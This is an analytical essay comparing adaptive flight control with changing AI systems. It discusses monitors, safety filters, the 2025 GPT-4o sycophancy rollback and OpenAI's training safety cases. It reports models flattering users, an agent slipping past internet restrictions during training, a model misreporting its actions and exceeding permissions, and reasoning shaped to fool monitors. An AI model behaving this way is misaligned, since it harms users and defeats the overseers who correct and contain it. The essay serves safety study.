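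## How far the lessons apply to AI systems that change in operation

Adaptive flight control seems to offer a precedent for approving AI systems that keep changing after their developers have tested them. The argument has four steps:

1. A test describes the system that engineers tested. If the system changes afterwards, the results may no longer apply to it.
2. Adaptive flight controllers change in this way. Engineers still flew some of them safely by limiting how far and how fast the parameters could move, watching for trouble with an independent monitor, and keeping a fallback.
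3. AI systems that learn in operation also change after testing.
4. The same measures can therefore make those AI systems safe.

The first step is sound, but adaptive control offers a partial way around it. A controller's parameters change while its adaptive law stays the same, so engineers can try to prove properties of the law. A chatbot often has no such constant law, because its developer may change the training data, the scoring and the software from one update to the next, and users supply some of the data.

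The second step is a precedent only for small automatic corrections and for larger ones under close supervision, not for large unsupervised changes. The Moon rocket's controller can at most halve or double a gain that already works, and it hardly changed the gain on Artemis I. The F-15's network and the Citation's learning controller could make larger changes, but test pilots were ready to take over.

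Most of the difficulty is in getting from the third step to the fourth, because the safeguards worked only under certain conditions. A monitor needs an agreed reference for correct behaviour and an error it can measure immediately. Limits on parameters are useful when there are few parameters, each has a known physical effect, and engineers have some model of what their equations leave out. In the Rohrs example, the safe limit of 17 on the feedback gain came from a lag that the designer had omitted. A fallback must also be safe at the moment it takes over.

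### The conditions in three kinds of system

The argument could apply to a frozen learned policy like those on the X-62A, to a controller that learns in use like the Citation's, or to a language-model agent, which is a program in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks. Such an agent can change because it stores notes and reads them in later sessions, or because its developer regularly releases new weights. Whether learning within a prompt also changes the controller is disputed. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) treats the recent history as the state of an unchanged policy, but one could equally say that a model that behaves differently after reading new examples has a new control law.

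| Condition | Frozen learned policy | Controller that learns in use | Language-model agent that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed reference for correct behaviour | A score for the task, plus clear flight limits | Yes, the commanded motion | Written guidelines, plus clear limits for some tasks |
| Error measurable at once | Yes for flight limits | Yes, apart from sensor delay | For some tasks, such as code that fails a test |
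| Few parameters with physical meaning | Usually not, but they do not change | Yes on the Citation | No, though people can read stored notes |
| Model of what is left out | Partial, from simulation and flight tests | Partial, from tests on real hardware | Poor, because it would have to cover users and other software |
| Safe fallback | Yes, on a healthy aircraft | Yes, on a healthy aircraft | Only where stopping is harmless |

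The argument from precedent is hardly necessary for the frozen policy, which is still the system that engineers tested. Its surroundings can change, but so can a conventional controller's. The Citation's controller meets most of the five conditions because its designers kept it small and gave it a commanded motion to follow. The language-model agent has difficulty meeting each of them.

A reference model specifies the correct response at every moment, such as 3.2 degrees per second after 0.15 seconds. Reinforcement learning often has no such reference. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated running robot that has six joints. A control engineer would give each joint a path to follow and measure how far it strayed, whereas a reinforcement-learning engineer can simply reward the robot for running fast. No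 reward value establishes that the robot is running correctly, so a monitor that tracks only the reward can't detect when a high score comes from unwanted behaviour.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose separating what people prefer from what they critically need. The system would maximise a score based on preferences while always satisfying constraints based on needs. This helps because people can agree that a shopping agent must not overspend even if they disagree about what it should buy. But constraints on conversation are hard to list. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot suggests fetching a bowl, which is harmless advice unless the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave.

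The same example shows why the error may not be measurable at once. The F-15's network updated its weights 80 times a second from the latest tracking error, whereas bad financial advice may take months to cause a loss. Delay also limits how strongly a developer can correct a system. Suppose the developer continuously corrects an error e at a rate g, using observations that are τ old:

de/dt = −g · e(t − τ)

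The error dies away only if the correction strength g times the delay τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. This limits g to about 15.7 per second when the delay is 0.1 seconds, but to about 0.22 per day when the delay is a week. Above that limit, the behaviour swings back and forth by growing amounts.

Limits on individual parameters also constrain behaviour less as the number of parameters grows. In pitch, the F-15's network added up seven weighted inputs. If each input is between −1 and 1 and no weight may move by more than 0.001, the output can change by at most 0.007. With 10,000 inputs, the same limit allows a change of 10. Language models have billions of weights in many layers, so a limit that looks strict for each weight may allow almost any behaviour.

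Stored notes have the advantage that a person can read them and a developer can erase them, as the Citation's engineers erased what their controller had learned after each trial. But a note's length is a poor guide to its effect. A one-sentence note that the user never wants to confirm a purchase could change an agent's behavior more than pages about the user's taste in furniture.

Aircraft designers learn about unmodeled dynamics by testing real actuators and structures, but the unmodeled part of a language-model agent's surroundings includes people. Control engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions and behaviour under which they expect a system to be safe. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example of aircraft collision avoidance, the domain includes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Nobody has comparable limits for what a user might do after reading a reply.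 Assuming the worst of every user would be safe but would make the system far too cautious. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using generative models to simulate people more realistically. This seems worth trying, though simulated users may not show the unusual reactions that developers also failed to foresee.

The obvious fallback for a chatbot is to refuse, but Pandya and colleagues point out that refusing is dangerous if the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. Developers can also restore an earlier version of a model, but that does not take back an email or payment that an agent has already sent.

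### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI had to restore an earlier version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

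A made-up example shows how changes that look acceptable separately can do harm together. Let a be the model's agreeableness, with 1 as the right amount, and let the total reward be

R = −m · (a − 1)² + u · a

Here m is the weight of the main signal, which penalises too much or too little agreement, and u is the weight of user feedback, which always rewards more agreement. Training that maximises R settles at a = 1 + u/(2m).

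| Change | m | u | Agreeableness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Main signal halved | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| User feedback added | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

Halving the main signal has no effect by itself, so testing that change alone would reveal no problem. But it doubles the excess when combined with user feedback.

The update did well on most of OpenAI's checks. It generally scored well on standard test questions, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and no measurement to support their impression. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals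 from users.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because the metrics OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that measures it. OpenAI overruled its expert testers, who were the more independent check.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend it monitored early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

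The GPT-4o case resembles parameter drift because in both, a biased signal pushed the system in one direction while measured performance looked good. In the Rohrs example, tracking improved as the feedback gain rose towards instability. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions evolve over time.

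But OpenAI trained the update as a batch, stopped training, tested the result and then released it, so the weights did not drift while people were using the model. Its engineers therefore had a fixed system to test, which people certifying adaptive controllers lack. They missed the fault because none of their formal tests looked for it, and a fixed flight controller with an incomplete specification could fail in the same way. The made-up model also settles at a wrong value instead of climbing without limit, so its behavior is more like the bias that a leak introduces than the drift that Rohrs and colleagues found.

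Batch updates could still form a slow adaptive loop if each one learned from users' reactions to the one before. Developers would then change the system every few weeks, with people and tests inside the loop. The time between batches removes the delay problem described earlier, as long as developers wait to measure the effects of one update before releasing the next.

Memory is closer to adaptation in flight, because it changes between updates and differs from user to user. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. A test with an empty memory would not reveal such cases, and restoring the old weights would not by itself remove the agent's stored memories. If the weights also changed continually, training on something new could damage what the network had learned before. A developer who updated weights for each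 user would have a separate system to test for each one.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good.

### What adaptive control and machine learning share

*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019), which has co-authors from Boeing and the Air Force Research Laboratory, points to mathematical similarities between the update laws used in the two fields. For example, the MIT rule is gradient descent on the squared error, and it takes the same form as the Lyapunov laws when the error is a known signal multiplied by the error in the parameter. The leak in sigma modification has the same form as weight decay, which machine-learning engineers use to keep a network's weights small.

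Adaptive control and reinforcement learning differ much more in their guarantees than in their equations. *Adaptive Control and Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (Annaswamy) describes adaptive control as a method for systems with specific model structures, for which it gives strict guarantees. Reinforcement learning applies to a much broader class of systems and can find near-optimal policies for very complex tasks. *Integration of Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control and Learning* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) combines the two. A learned policy in the outer loop sets a path suited to the expected dynamics, and an adaptive controller in the inner loop steers the real system towards it.

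Vernade and colleagues use a similar arrangement on their running robot. The learned policy decides how the robot should move, and a model reference adaptive controller makes each joint follow. They model each joint as a simple second-order system and treat everything else as a disturbance, an approximation that is useful only if the disturbance is small. They suggest the same division for other systems, including legged robots, prostheses and chemical plants. In these systems, the division puts continual adaptation in an inner loop with a measurable physical error, where the conditions for adaptation hold, but a chatbot has no obvious inner loop of this kind.

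*From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) emphasises what engineers can guarantee after a limited amount of data. Older adaptive theory mostly described what happens eventually, while the newer results, several of them from Benjamin Recht's group at Berkeley, bound how far a learning controller is from the best one at any given time. For linear systems with a quadratic cost, the best methods keep the total excess cost roughly proportional to the square root of time, so the average excess falls to about a tenth when the controller runs 100 times as long.

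The theorems of 1980 lacked this kind of guarantee, but it becomes weaker as systems grow. Matni and colleagues cite a lower bound on how long a persistently exciting controller needs to bring a linear system's variation below a chosen level. The bound grows with the square of the number of state variables, so it is 10,000 times as high for 200 variables as for 2. A language-model agent is also far from linear.

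### Safety filters for language-model agents

Other researchers want to apply control theory directly to generative models. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, needs formal control theory. *When control meets large language models* (2026) proposes treating a language model as a dynamical system and analysing its stability, but lists unexpected behaviour and safety-critical physical systems among the unsolved problems.

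Pandya and colleagues built something more concrete, a safety filter that applies runtime assurance to agents that work with text. A monitor estimates whether the agent could still avoid failure after its next action. If not, a fallback policy chooses a different action. The monitor's estimate approximates

V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

where ℓ is the distance from failure. V is the closest the agent would come to failure if it did its best from now on, so a negative V means that failure is already unavoidable.

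In one of their tests, a simulated shop, the agent had a $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart holds $110 of goods, and the five most expensive items cost $13 each. Removing those five leaves $45, which is within budget. If the agent instead starts by removing a $4 item, the lowest total it can reach is $54. That first removal lowers the total but makes failure certain, and a filter that checked only the current total would not detect this.

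In a simulated driving task, the filter's own policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5%. A filter with direct access to the simulator's state succeeded in 85.2%, so the text-based filter came fairly close to what was achievable. In the shop, the text-based filter's own policy succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without the filter.

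The filter does not need access to the agent's weights, and Pandya and colleagues used the same one with several models. This is its most useful property for systems that change, because updating the agent need not invalidate the filter. The proof for the altitude floor had the same advantage.

That proof required a backup that engineers could verify. But here the monitor and the fallback are both learned, using a language model with about a billion parameters. The monitor recognised only 56% of the actions from which the fallback then failed to recover. It therefore overestimated the fallback's ability to recover, the same error that put the aircraft below the floor in the earlier table. A failure rate of 18.8% is also far above what aviation would accept, although the filter is an early research system.

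In another experiment, the task was harder because the filter could only advise a human driver, simulated by a second language model. When the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, the filter reduced failures from 67.8% to 57.1%. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator with reliable signals about safety, and that each filter serves one fixed definition of failure. These requirements correspond to the agreed reference and measurable error discussed earlier, and a developer can supply them much more easily for a budget or a collision than for sycophancy.

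### Doubts about carrying the guarantees over

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, gives reasons for doubt even where the system is physical. It finds that guarantees are weakest where the model issues actions directly. The stability of systems that a language model switches between modes remains largely unanalysed, and most evaluations rely on simulation without a closed feedback loop.

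According to the survey, the best compromise is to let the language model adjust, within explicit limits, the parameters of a controller that engineers have already certified. This is much like the Moon rocket's design. Flight control is a good precedent for such systems, provided that engineers also check the effects of changing the parameters quickly.

More basically, stability may not be the right thing to prove for conversation. In an aircraft, signals that grow without limit destroy the structure, so keeping them bounded is at least part of safety. A language model's reply is always a string of limited length drawn from a fixed vocabulary, so it is bounded whatever it says. GPT-4o was stable in this sense even while it was encouraging people's worst impulses. A useful theorem would have to cover the consequences of the reply, and nobody has an equation for those comparable to the one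 for pitch rate. Even with known equations, Vernade and colleagues note, finding a suitable Lyapunov function is hard, and researchers have written thousands of papers on it over three decades.

Less formal lessons still apply despite these objections. Developers can keep the monitor's data separate from the training signal, test changes together as well as one at a time, and keep the previous version ready. None of these measures provides a proof, but each addresses something that went wrong with GPT-4o.

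### Safety cases for training runs

The comparison with flight is closer during training than after release. In reinforcement learning, a model's weights change repeatedly as it acts, and it may have tools that can affect other computers. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a training task at the time.

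On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Jacklin and Rushby had recommended for adaptive flight control. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, but OpenAI would use them earlier, while the system is still changing. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

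The proposed case covers the model's alignment, the containment of its actions and the monitoring of its behaviour. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. Another staff member looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time, and a discovery that undermines the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

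That last provision addresses the first step of the argument from precedent. The evidence applies only while its assumptions hold, so the developer has to monitor them and stop when one fails. Wilkinson and colleagues had asked for much the same in adaptive flight control.

OpenAI also wants to keep one monitor independent of the training. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can check it for signs of misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the automated graders that score the model during training should not see this reasoning. If they did, the training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. The GPT-4o update lacked this kind of separation between the reward and the A/B test.

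The monitoring is slow by the standards of flight control. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system, which OpenAI had introduced by August, that aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, whereas the F-15's limiter disengaged the network in a tenth of a second. Containment therefore has to hold for much longer than it did in the aircraft. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models.

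By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should take place without live internet access, and that the company has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. Restricting what a model can reach is a sensible substitute for restricting its weights where limits on individual parameters mean little, and it resembles the limits on speed and altitude in the F-15 flights. It helps less after release, when an agent needs access to other systems to be useful. The September guidelines did not cover deployment.

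In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because a list of risks leaves out any that nobody has thought of. thezvi also argues that an attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because a safeguard that keeps catching attempts can hide the fact that the model is getting worse, as the MH-96 hid failed components by raising the gain in the remaining channel.

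There is some evidence that the new checks affect decisions. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go beyond what it had permission to do. In 2025, the company had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

OpenAI has since proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Like airspeed in a gain schedule, perplexity is useful only if it tracks the quantity that matters, which here is capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal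 also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. For its own training runs, OpenAI is both the developer and the approving authority, as NASA was for the Moon rocket.
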